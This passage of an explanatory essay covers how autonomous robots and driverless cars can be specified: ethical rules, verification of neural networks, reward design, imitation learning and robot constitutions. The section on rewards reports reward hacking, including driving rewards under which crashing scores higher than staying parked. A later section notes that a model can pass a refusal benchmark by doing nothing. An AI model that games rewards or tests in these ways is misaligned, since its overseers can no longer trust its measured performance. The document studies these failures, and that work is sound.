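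The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots in the late 2000s, with funding from the US Army. The governor checks every proposed use of lethal force before the robot can fire. It permits force only if at least one constraint, for instance from the rules of engagement, requires it and none forbids it. If force is permitted, the governor looks for the weapon and aim that would do the least harm to civilians. Withholding fire by default is sensible, but the governor relies on the robot to tell a combatant from a civilian and on someone to quantify "proportionate" harm.

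Two standards cover the design process instead. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, describes how an organisation should gather the values of the people a system affects, rank them, turn them into requirements and record its decisions. The British standard BS 8611 gives designers guidance on finding ethical hazards, such as deception, loss of privacy or overdependence on a robot, and reducing the risks. Neither specifies what a robot should do when a user who is undressed wants the curtains open. Two companies could follow IEEE 7000 faithfully and build robots that behave in opposite ways, though each should be able to show whom it consulted and why it made its choice. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) concluded that the field still needed processes and standards for specifying ethical, legal and social requirements, and ways to translate those requirements into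 specifications that engineers can verify.

### Can ethics be codified?

One objection is that applying moral terms requires judgement. *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* discusses the political theorist Joan Tronto's view that general principles are too broad to justify particular acts of care. Dignity is a good example. Townsend and colleagues list actions that might express it in adult care, including using a person's preferred title, keeping their health information confidential, letting them make their own tea and helping them with religious dress. They reply that rules need to capture only some definite parts of dignity, not all of it.

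This is a reasonable reply, but the curtain rule still needs judgement about what "undressed" means. A man without a shirt may not mind being seen, while a woman who covers her hair in public may feel undressed without her scarf. The robot could store a definition for each user. "Highly distressed" is harder, because the robot has to infer it from a voice or a face. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes fuzzy logic for SLEEC rules, which would represent distress as a matter of degree, but someone would still have to decide how much distress outweighs a given degree of exposure.

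The worked rule also has a moral flaw. The robot refuses a user who calmly says "I know I'm undressed, open them anyway", but opens the curtains for one who screams. The rule gives more weight to distress than to a considered choice, although consent was supposed to be a proxy for autonomy. It could also expose a user with dementia who is distressed and doesn't realise that people can see in. Asking calm users to confirm would fix the first problem but not the second. An advantage of writing the rule down is that anyone can find these flaws by reading it. They would be much harder to spot if a robot had learned the same behaviour from examples.

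People also disagree about what the norms should be. The experts in De Sanctis and colleagues' study disagreed even about why a robot should not share a patient's data without consent. Two saw this as protecting autonomy, and one saw it as a purely legal requirement. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* argues that letting selected experts or stakeholders choose a robot's norms risks paternalism, because they may impose their own idea of what is good for other people.

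De Sanctis, Inverardi and Pelliccione (2024), in *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity*, offer a partial answer by separating "hard" ethics, set by law, from "soft" ethics, which covers personal preferences that users could set themselves. The user could then tell the robot in advance that she doesn't care who sees her. This works well if she is the only person affected, but less well if she shares the room or if relatives choose the settings for someone with dementia. Townsend and colleagues don't expect consultation to end every disagreement, but argue that it makes the outcome legitimate and shows where people differ. Their argument is more convincing if the people who will live with the robot take part.

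Some moral requirements can't all hold at once, however carefully people write them. Definitions of fairness are the best-known case. Suppose software predicts which care-home residents will fall, and a robot checks on those residents at night. In this invented example, one group of residents falls more often than another:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100 | 100 |
| Residents who will fall | 50 | 20 |
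| Correct predictions of a fall | 40 | 16 |
| False alarms | 10 | 4 |
| Share of falls predicted | 80% | 80% |
| Share of predicted falls that happen | 80% | 80% |
| Share of other residents woken needlessly | 20% | 5% |

The software treats the groups equally by two measures and very unequally by the third. When groups fall at different rates, no useful predictor that gives any false alarms can make all three measures equal. Alexandra Chouldechova proved this in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result. A night nurse with imperfect foresight would face the same conflict, so the proofs are a weak reason not to formalise fairness, though they are sometimes taken as one. Formalising the definitions forces people to choose between them, and in this example they might reasonably care most about predicting falls.

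Another objection is that no list of exceptions can be complete. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that no set of rules could describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and Townsend and colleagues agree. For example, the window might face a blank wall, the request might come from a visitor, or the room might be on fire, with rescuers outside who need to see in. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that emergencies involve "states of exception", so a robot that responds to them must adapt its norms to the situation.

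Townsend and colleagues suggest stopping when more exceptions would add no confidence. This suits the curtain rule, where a missing exception usually means some lost daylight or some embarrassment. It suits the fall rule less well, where the missing case left an unconscious person without help. Arnold and Scheutz (2022), in *Extended Norms*, argue that norms should not exist only as separate rules inside the machine, because people and robots may need to negotiate them as they interact. The robot can do this with the curtains by asking the person, but not after a fall that leaves the person unconscious.

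*Norm mining, identification, and detection* reviews methods for machines to learn norms from observed behaviour, on the grounds that nobody can write down every norm and that norms change. A robot that learned this way might pick up exceptions nobody had listed. It might also mistake lapses for norms, and leave the curtains open because busy carers often forget to close them.

Calinescu and colleagues accept that some robots should not be deployed. They regard cancelling the project as a good outcome if people can't agree on the rules, or if the robot can't reliably tell whether someone on the floor is conscious.

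## How can anyone specify what a learned component should do?

A care robot uses a neural network trained on labelled examples to detect whether someone on the floor is conscious, and a car uses one to detect whether a school bus's lights are flashing. Developers use learning for these jobs because nobody can write the rules by hand. An image of 1920 × 1080 pixels is a list of about 6.2 million numbers, and a rule for "pedestrian" would have to pick out exactly the lists that show one. The concept is hard to define even in words. A man pushing a bicycle probably counts, and so does a woman lying in the road after a fall, but a life-size figure on a poster doesn't. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, call "pedestrian" an inherently unspecifiable concept.

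The school bus calculation avoided this problem because it assumed that the detector works. To replace that assumption with evidence, the company has to define "works" without stating a condition on pixels. It can do this in several ways, but each gives only a partial definition.

### Small changes to one image

The most studied is local robustness. It starts from one image x₀ whose correct label c is known, and requires the network f to give that label to every image that is almost identical:

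for every image x: if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then f(x) = c

Here xᵢ is the i-th number in the image, and ε is the most that any number may change. Suppose ε is 1 and the image has 32 × 32 pixels, which makes 3,072 colour values from 0 to 255. Each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, so the formula covers 3^3,072 images, or about 10^1,465. A mathematical proof can cover all of these images, which are far too many to test.

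To a person, however, all these images look the same. If x₀ shows a flashing bus from 30 metres, the formula does not cover the same bus from 29 metres, because moving closer changes many pixels by far more than one step. It doesn't cover any other bus either. And if somebody labelled x₀ wrongly, a proof shows only that the network gives the same wrong label to every image the formula covers.

A robustness requirement makes sense only for chosen images, not for every possible image. A computer can turn a photograph of the bus with its lights on into one with them off in at most 255 steps, changing no pixel value by more than one at each step. If the network had to give every image the same label as its neighbours, the label could never change along the way, so both photographs would get the same label.

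Developers usually choose a test set and report the share of images on which the network is both correct and provably robust. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give figures in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* for networks trained to make such proofs succeed. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with ε at 2, one network classified 83.5% of the images correctly and was provably robust on 66.0%. With ε at 8, another network of the same design scored 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these photographs correctly, so obtaining the guarantee lowers accuracy considerably.

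### Networks whose inputs mean something

Specifications are easier to write when the inputs are physical quantities. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for pilotless aircraft. Its designers stored the advice for each situation in a very large table, which a prototype replaced with 45 small networks to save memory. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice ("clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right), and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

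Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). Two of them, with rounded numbers, are:

- *Property 2.* If the other aircraft is at least 17 km away and flying at 18 m/s or less, while one's own is doing at least 349 m/s, "clear of conflict" does not get the highest score.
- *Property 3.* If the other aircraft is about 500 metres straight ahead and flying fast towards one's own, "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score.

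A pilot can read these properties and object to them. Property 2, for instance, is weak. It requires only that "clear of conflict" not be the worst advice about a slow aircraft 17 km away, though one might expect it to be the best.

A toy network shows how a program can prove something about infinitely many inputs. Suppose the input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron computes 2x − 1 and replaces negative results with zero, so its value h lies between 0 and 0.2. The output is 3 − 4h, which therefore lies between 2.2 and 3, so it exceeds 2 for every input in this range. In larger networks, such bounds are often too loose to prove the property. The program then splits the input range, or separates the cases where a neuron's result is negative from those where it is not, and tries again on each part.

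In 2017 some of the ACAS Xu checks took days, and some never finished. At VNN-COMP in July 2026, three programs settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of about two minutes for each. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The competition also included much larger networks:

| Network | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | Same label after small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 proved |
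| A cut-down version of the object detector YOLOv2 | Still finds the same object after small changes | 66 of 72 proved |
| Indoor object classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters | Same label after a tiny camera movement, for example 0.01 mm | 93 of 100 proved, 6 violated |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with up to 1.8 million parameters | Same label after changes of 1 to 15 steps per value | None proved, 36 of 45 violated |

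Size is evidently no longer the main obstacle. The traffic-sign networks are far smaller than VGG-16, and one recognises 96% of German test signs, yet small changes could mislead them in most of the cases tried. But the specifications remain modest, since a car's camera moves by more than 0.01 mm whenever the engine vibrates.

Some researchers specify an image-processing network's behaviour in physical quantities instead of pixels by putting a second network, which generates the images, in front of it. In one VNN-COMP task, the generator takes a distance and four other numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. The other network estimates the distance from the image, and the specification requires this estimate to stay close to the true distance in metres. The best verification programs proved 8 of the 21 cases and found counterexamples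 in 12. But a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so the developer has to assume that these resemble real camera images.

The specification language has also been a limit. Until 2026 the standard format, VNN-LIB, had no direct way to compare two runs of a network, so it could not readily express a hyperproperty such as monotonicity, which requires a larger input to give a larger output. Version 2.0 can express such properties. In the competition's 50 new monotonicity tasks for ACAS Xu, the programs found a counterexample every time. The networks may be faulty, or good advice may not be monotonic.

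### Working backwards from the brakes

None of these properties specifies how good the school bus detector has to be for the car to stop in time. Engineers can determine that by working backwards from the system's requirement.

In the earlier example, the car approaches at 13 m/s, needs 27.6 metres to react and stop, and must halt 6 metres short of the bus. The planner must therefore hear about the lights by the time the bus is 33.6 metres away. Suppose the detector processes ten frames a second, so the car moves 1.3 metres between frames. Suppose also that the planner waits for three reports in a row, because one false report would otherwise make the car brake for nothing. If the lights are already flashing as the car approaches, the distance at which the detector can first see them determines how many frames it gets:

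| Lights first visible at | Frames before 33.6 m | Frames it may miss at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 4 | 1 |
| 50 m | 12 | 9 |
| 60 m | 20 | 17 |

For a range of 50 metres, the count is (50 − 33.6) / 1.3 = 12.6, which allows 12 complete intervals. The detector can miss nine frames and still deliver three reports in time.

It is tempting to write the requirement as "never miss more than nine frames in a row", but that would be wrong. A detector that misses every third frame never misses two in a row, and it never gives three reports in a row either, so the car would drive past the bus. The requirement that follows from the braking distance is:

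*On every approach, the detector reports the flashing lights in three successive frames among the first twelve after the bus comes within 50 metres.*

A tester can check this specification on recordings. It differs from the measures that developers usually report, the most common of which is recall, the share of real objects that the network finds. Two detectors, each tested on 1,000 approaches of 12 frames, could both miss 600 of the 12,000 frames and so have a recall of 95%. The first might miss a single frame on each of 600 approaches, and the car would always stop. The second might miss all 12 frames on 50 approaches, perhaps because the sun is low, and the car would pass 50 buses. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite research for the general point that high recall does not directly translate into safe operation, nor low recall into unsafe operation.

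The same caution applies to probabilities, because the detector's errors in consecutive frames may not be independent. A red advertising sign that causes a false report of flashing lights in one frame will probably cause one in the next two. If the detector made this error in one frame in 1,000 and the errors were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 28,000 hours of driving. With errors like those caused by the sign, they would probably occur more often.

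The derivation also depends on context. At 7 m/s the car needs much less distance, so the detector could miss more frames. Shahbeigi and Hawkins give a similar example, in which missing a speed-limit sign matters less on an empty highway than on a busy one. Engineers need either a single figure for the detector that covers the worst case the operational design domain allows, or a different figure for each speed.

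Requiring a learned component to detect the lights "on every approach" is still too strict. Engineers have to replace that phrase with a permitted failure rate and say which approaches count, including whether the detector has to see the lights through frost on the lens.

### What people can still recognise

One answer is that a learned component should recognise whatever a person can recognise in an image. Hu, Salay and colleagues turned this idea into requirements that a computer can check in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022). They measured how much an image can change before people start to make mistakes, and required the network to handle changes up to that point.

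They chose eight alterations that imitate hazards from a computer vision checklist, including frost, blur and changes of brightness. To compare the alterations, they used an existing measure of image quality. The visual change Δ is 1 minus the quality score, so 0 means no visible harm and values near 1 mean little of the original information is left.

About 2,000 people recruited online then saw images for 0.2 seconds each and chose "car" or "not car". For the main set of photographs, they gave 80,000 answers, half about original images and half about altered ones. The researchers sorted the altered images by Δ and used a statistical test to find where people's performance dropped. They did this for accuracy, and separately for whether people gave the same answers as for the originals:

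| Alteration | Δ at which accuracy drops | Δ at which answers change |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-focus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Random colour changes | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Each column gives a requirement. For frost, the network's accuracy on images with Δ up to 0.84 must be no lower than on the originals. For images with Δ up to 0.91, its answers must stay as consistent as they are after barely visible changes. Testers don't need labelled images to check the second requirement, so they can easily apply it to recordings from the road.

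These ranges are far wider than the neighbourhoods in robustness proofs, and Hu and colleagues report that their tests revealed weaknesses that other methods missed in 13 image classifiers. They also conclude that ResNet50, a widely used classifier, fails both requirements for random noise. For a network to pass, the tests must show with 95% confidence that it loses no accuracy. ResNet50's estimated loss was 0.45 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.61, so it did not pass, but these figures do not establish that it does worse than the requirement demands.

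The requirements are also relative to the network's own performance on unaltered images. In an illustration by Hu and colleagues, ResNet50 recognises one of three original photographs and a third of the altered versions, so it meets the accuracy requirement. A detector that performs poorly in clear conditions and equally poorly in frost would also pass. Engineers therefore need a separate requirement for accuracy on unaltered images.

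The experiment may set the human standard too low, because a driver looks at a bus for longer than 0.2 seconds and sees it move. The thresholds also apply only to images like those tested. On a second set with much lower resolution, people's accuracy in frost dropped at 0.61 instead of 0.84. A company would have to repeat the experiment for its own cameras, and for flashing lights instead of cars. That seems practical, since Hu and colleagues point out that labelling a training set takes far more human effort.

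### The dataset as a specification

In practice, the labelled images that developers use to train and test a detector are the fullest description of what it should do. They show, case by case, what counts as a pedestrian, for example. If the dataset serves as a specification, it can have requirements of its own.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems), a method that Hawkins and others published in 2021, does this as part of a six-stage process for building a safety case for a learned component. It sorts the requirements on data under four headings. The examples on the right are invented:

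| Heading | For the school bus detector |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The images come from the car's own type of camera, on roads inside its operational design domain |
| Completeness | They cover every combination of light, weather, distance and angle in that domain |
| Accuracy | The labels say correctly whether the lights are flashing |
| Balance | Rare cases, such as flashing lights in snow, appear often enough for the network to learn them |

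The number of test images needed to cover every combination of conditions grows quickly. Five kinds of lighting, four of weather, six distances, five angles and three degrees of obstruction make 1,800 combinations. With 50 test images for each, the developer needs 90,000. Even if the detector gets all 50 right for one combination, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it finds the lights at least 94% of the time under those conditions. The list of conditions may also leave out one that matters, just as an operational design domain can.

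A learned component's measured accuracy depends on the labels people assign, and people don't always label consistently. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe an experiment in which people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels 81% of the time. Judging whether a figure in the road is a pedestrian is probably easier than sorting web pages, but borderline cases raise the same difficulty. Companies give their labellers written instructions for such cases. These instructions are a specification in ordinary language, and a safety reviewer might learn more from reading them than from examining the network.

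Salay and Czarnecki, whose work the survey discusses, take another approach and propose partial specifications, which state part of the concept explicitly. An engineer who cannot define a pedestrian can still describe one roughly as a jointed frame of limbs, and use that description to check images and outputs. Such a rule would catch some absurd answers, but it could also reject a person in a wheelchair or under a large umbrella.

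ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, applies similar ideas to road vehicles. It treats a dataset much like an engineered product, with its own requirements, design, checks and maintenance. Like AMLAS, it mainly sets out what developers must decide and justify, and it leaves specifics to the manufacturer, such as how many images of buses in low sun to include.

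Shahbeigi and Hawkins find that this is where the guidance runs out. They conclude that AMLAS and its companion method for whole systems do not explain in detail how to write requirements for learned components, or how to judge whether the requirements are good enough. The criticism carries some weight, since Hawkins is criticising his own method. They list other gaps:

- Robustness has no agreed definition, and most work treats one kind of disturbance at a time, without its operating context.
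- Words such as "complete" need something to compare the dataset with, and they found only one project that supplies it, by collecting the relevant concepts of a field and checking which ones the data contain.
- Developers keep retraining their networks, which breaks the links between requirements and behaviour.
- Industry has not widely adopted the tools that researchers have proposed.

For the broken links, they recommend satisfaction arguments, the kind of reasoning van Lamsweerde describes. In the school bus example, one can use such an argument to deduce "three reports in twelve frames" from the braking distance, but nobody can currently calculate from that requirement which images the developer should collect. So the developer has to train the network, test it and collect more images where it fails.

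### When the interface disappears

All of this depends on the detector having its own output. In a conventional driverless car, the detector passes a message such as "school bus, 34 metres, lights flashing" to the planner, and engineers write the detector's requirements in terms of that message. An end-to-end network turns camera images into a steering angle or a planned path without producing such a message. It learns to do this from recordings of human driving and sometimes from rewards. The chip company Nvidia demonstrated a simple version in 2016, and companies such as Tesla and Wayve have since built cars that use this approach.

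Developers have a good reason to remove the interface, because a planner that receives only a list of objects is limited to the information someone chose to include. When the driver of the broken-down bus waves the car past, the list might show only "pedestrian, stationary", whereas an end-to-end network can in principle respond to the wave.

The drawback is that the backward derivation has no intermediate output to stop at. A requirement such as "three reports in twelve frames" is meaningless for a network that makes no reports. Sogokon and colleagues remark that once learned components are part of a control loop, it becomes unclear what counts as a genuine specification. Testers can still check rules about the whole car, such as G (flashing → ¬passing), in simulation or on recordings, because they can find out independently whether the lights were flashing. But they need complete drives,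 or simulations that react to the car, whereas labelled photographs would have been enough to test a detector. If the car passes a bus with flashing lights, they also can't easily tell whether it failed to detect the lights or detected them and drove on.

In one VNN-COMP task, a network steers a taxiing aircraft directly from images. A generator in front of it again produces the images, taking the aircraft's position and heading as input. Researchers approximated the combined network with a set of linear formulas, each covering its own range of inputs, and required the steering command to stay within a margin of the formula for that range. Several programs proved this in 59 of 60 cases and disproved it in the other. But the formulas describe what the network already does, so the proofs show only that the approximation is close. Someone would still have to show that steering by the formulas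 keeps the aircraft on the taxiway.

Developers can restore part of the interface by training the network to report what it detects as well as output driving commands. The reports may not reflect what determines those commands, so the network could report flashing lights and still pass the bus. Engineers can at least require the network to brake whenever it reports flashing lights, and a computer can check that rule on every frame. The rule doesn't help when the network fails to report the lights.

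A stronger remedy is to add a separate detector and a simple braking rule that can overrule the end-to-end network. This gives engineers a component whose requirements they can again derive from the braking distance. It also limits the benefit of removing the interface, because the car will stop for the broken-down bus and stay there while the bus driver waves it on, unless someone has given the braking rule an exception for waving.

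## Can behaviour be specified by rewards, examples or written instructions?

Developers train an end-to-end driving network by giving it a score to maximise or recordings to copy, rather than by writing rules for cases such as school buses. Robots and software agents built on language models can also take instructions in ordinary words. With any of these methods, a system may respond sensibly to a case nobody listed, such as a bus driver waving it past, but it is much harder to say what would count as breaking the specification.

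### What a reward asks for

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward after every step. Training adjusts the system to maximise the expected return, which is the sum of these rewards. The return specifies behaviour by ranking all traces from best to worst, whereas a temporal logic formula only divides them into those that satisfy it and those that violate it.

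If the ranking puts a bad trace above a good one, training the system more effectively makes its behaviour worse. Developers call this reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as models settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object that such terms blame the system for correctly optimising a flawed score.

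Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten rewards closely. Their simplest check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return. One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and takes away 0.00002 points for a completely wrecked car, so wrecking the car cancels out 0.02 millimetres of progress. Over a 1 km route, the crash earns 501 points and the parked car earns none.

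Another check works out how far a car must drive per crash before its return beats staying parked. Take a reward from 2018 for teaching a car to cross a junction. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume a path of 20 metres that takes 4 seconds:

| Outcome | Time penalty | Other points | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
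| Gets across in 4 s | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Stays still until the 20 s limit | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Let p be the share of attempts that succeed. Driving and staying still have the same expected return when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1 / 10.9 ≈ 0.835. That is about 5.06 successful crossings for every crash. Adding the half crossing before the crash gives 5.56 × 20 ≈ 111 metres. Under this reward, a car that crashes more rarely than once every 111 metres is better than a parked one. The result also depends on a setting that seems to have nothing to do with safety. If the time limit is 60 seconds, as it was for junctions with a blocked view, staying still costs 3 points and the distance falls to 47 metres.

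None of the nine rewards requires a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest breaks even at about 1 km per crash, while Knox and colleagues estimate that the drunk teenager crashes about once in 2,000 km. This rough estimate assumes that drinking multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober driver of the same age would cover about 75,000 km per crash. To require 75,000 km per crash, the junction reward would need a collision penalty of nearly 7 million points instead of 10.

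Training on the junction reward still pushes a car towards fewer crashes, because a car that never crashes scores higher than one that crashes every 111 metres. The low penalty matters when driving more safely takes longer. Waiting one more second loses 0.05 points and a crash loses about 10.9, so the best policy under this reward takes a crash risk of up to 1 in 220 to save a second.

Designers have a practical reason to keep the penalty low. With a high penalty, a learner that still drives badly may do best by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

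Thirteen of the 19 publications also reward behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. This practice, called reward shaping, gives the learner hints long before it reaches a destination. It can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably.

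Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to give hints without this side effect. The designer assigns a value Φ to every state, such as minus the distance left to travel, and adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. Over a whole trip, these additions sum to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If the designer sets Φ to zero wherever a trip can end, the total rewards for all trips from the same starting point change by the same amount, so the trips' ranking stays the same. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight papers with shaped rewards, and none discussed such a guarantee.

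The real goals are hard to score too. If a car earns points for the share of the route it covers, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second taxi. They propose expressing all outcomes in money. Some figures already exist; for example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. People would be able to see the prices, though they would dispute them. All eight teams that described their design process instead adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

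### Rewards with a memory

Suppose a robot should visit the kitchen and then the office. Reaching the office deserves a reward only if the robot has already been to the kitchen, but its current position doesn't show that. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 to deal with tasks like this. A reward machine is a state machine that changes state when certain propositions become true and gives out rewards as it does so:

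| State | Event | New state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Robot enters the kitchen | Kitchen visited | 0 |
| Start | Robot enters the office | Failed | 0 |
| Kitchen visited | Robot enters the office | Done | 1 |

The learner receives the machine's state along with its own sensor data, so it can learn to behave differently before and after visiting the kitchen. Software can build such machines from temporal logic formulas about finite traces, so the designer can write a formula and train the learner with the resulting machine.

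A reward machine specifies the order of events exactly, but it still depends on detectors to determine whether each proposition is true. If a detector misidentifies the pantry as the kitchen, the robot receives its reward without going to the kitchen.

Requirements without a time limit cause a different problem. If a developer rewards a car only for satisfying G (flashing → ¬passing) over an unlimited run, any car that sometimes errs at random will eventually violate the formula, so the learner earns no extra reward for erring less often. Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved in 2021 that no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a number of trials set in advance, unless a fixed number of steps always settles whether a trace satisfies the LTL formula. A very rare event can violate an "always" requirement, and no fixed number of trials can rule out an event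 that is rare enough. Developers can instead count violations per thousand encounters, which is a sensible goal but a different requirement.

Formulas do seem to help in training. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote safety conditions in signal temporal logic for simulated robot arms and used them to label runs as safe or unsafe. Further training on these labels raised one system's share of safe runs on tabletop tasks from 85.0% to 90.8%, though about one run in 11 still broke a condition.

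### Learning from examples

Most people find it easier to demonstrate good driving than to define a score for it. In imitation learning, a network learns to predict what a human driver did in each recorded situation. The network can learn behaviour nobody thought to write down, such as slowing near a playground. The method's best-known weakness is that errors can compound. A small steering mistake takes the car to a position that human drivers rarely reach, so the recordings contain few relevant examples and the next mistake may be larger. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that, in the worst case, the expected total error grows with the square of the trip's length.

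Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward that would explain what the drivers did. The car can then plan for itself where it has no recordings to copy. But many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every trace equally good, including the drivers' own. A common remedy is to assume that people choose better traces more often, with probability proportional to e^G, where G is the return.

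This still leaves a good deal open, as rolling stops show. In a rolling stop, the driver slows to walking pace at a stop sign and carries on without ever standing still. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 recorded drivers roll through, 300 stop, and stopping takes 2 seconds longer. Let w be the cost of each second to the drivers and n the value they place on a full stop. Then

700 / 300 = e^(2w − n), so 2w − n ≈ 0.85

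Many pairs of numbers satisfy this equation:

| Cost of a second, w | Value of a full stop, n | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0 | Drivers see no value in a full stop, and 300 happened to make one |
| 1 | 1.15 | Drivers accept the rule, but often put their time first |
| 5 | 9.15 | Drivers take the rule very seriously and are in a great hurry |

Recordings from junctions where a full stop delays drivers by different amounts could separate w from n. But n would still measure only how much drivers care about stopping, and the law requires them to stop however little they care. A habit could also be mistaken for a norm, because drivers who brake out of habit where a speed camera used to stand produce the same data as drivers who are obeying a rule. People usually tell a norm from a habit by what follows when someone departs from it, such as a fine, a honk or an apology, and recordings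 of positions and speeds contain none of these.

A system that copied ordinary drivers would therefore also copy their offences. In the Munich motorway recordings, nearly two thirds of vehicles broke at least one formalised rule. Regulators may not accept common practice as an excuse. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their software let them roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Tesla's engineers built that feature deliberately, but a network trained on human driving could learn the same behaviour without anyone intending it.

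Programs can also mine formulas from traces. The engineer supplies a template with a blank, such as

G (reach-sign → F[0,5] speed ≤ c)

and the program finds the smallest c that fits the recordings. Suppose that the lowest speeds of ten drivers at the sign were 0, 0, 0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.9 and 4 m/s. The program returns 4, or 1.9 if the engineer lets it ignore the worst tenth. Neither number is the law. However, anyone who knows the law can read "speed ≤ 1.9" and see that the number should be zero. Nobody could find the same fault by reading the weights of a neural network.

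Learned rewards are harder to check than mined formulas. Knox and colleagues point out that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the right one, though their tests can catch some errors. An engineer can still check whether a learned reward ranks a crash above a parked car.

### Written instructions for robots

In 2024 Google DeepMind gave a group of office robots a "robot constitution", a list of rules in plain English that a language model applied when it chose tasks for them. Some rules, such as not injuring a human being, came from Isaac Asimov's fiction, while others were more practical, such as not handling sharp objects.

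Simple rules like these can easily be too broad. A ban on sharp objects would stop a robot from clearing broken glass away from a toddler. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025) therefore introduces a way to generate constitutions automatically from real-world data and to amend rules that lack nuance. It also introduces the ASIMOV benchmark, which measures how often a model's judgement of what is acceptable agrees with people's. The benchmark contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions, and was built from photographs of real scenes and hospital injury reports. Of the 339 constitutions compared, the best reached 84.3% agreement, averaged over a normal and an adversarial mode. Models did better with it than with human-written constitutions or none, but still disagreed with people about one time in six.

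A model can also understand a rule and fail to apply it to what the camera shows. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ASIMOV-2.0, which contains 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with a physical constraint. For example, the constraint might be that the robot can lift 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two, and the user asks the model to point to the objects the robot may lift. The leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. On the images, the models tested broke the constraint in 38.6% to 75% of cases. These models are now more than a year old, and Jindal and colleagues found that longer reasoning and extra training both helped.

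Under the image test's exact criterion, a model fails if any of its points lands on a forbidden object. A model can therefore avoid failing by pointing at nothing, just as a car can obey a rule against passing school buses by never moving.

Google introduced a successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, on 30 July 2026 to test a model that plans a robot's work and hands the movements to a second model. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the benchmark measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, add that Google's new planner halts a humanoid robot when someone comes near and resumes once the area is clear. An engineer could write this halt-and-resume behaviour as a formula, but a formula for "ask when uncertain"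 would be much harder to write.

*HazardArena* (2026) tests a robot's refusal of unsafe tasks separately from its skill. It pairs a safe scene with an unsafe one that has the same layout and needs the same movements. For example, the safe task could be pouring water into a bowl, and the unsafe one pouring it over a plugged-in extension lead. A robot that completes both tasks has failed to refuse the unsafe one. If it completes only the safe task, a lack of skill can't explain the difference.

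### From lists of rules to values

OpenAI has moved away from trying to list every case in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described an earlier version as "intended to be comprehensive" about the reasons for refusing a request. In October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

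Models should, first of all, faithfully serve what people value, and instructions are usually the clearest sign of what that is. OpenAI keeps some firm boundaries and human oversight, but it has retired much of its detailed guidance on style. It argues that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter.

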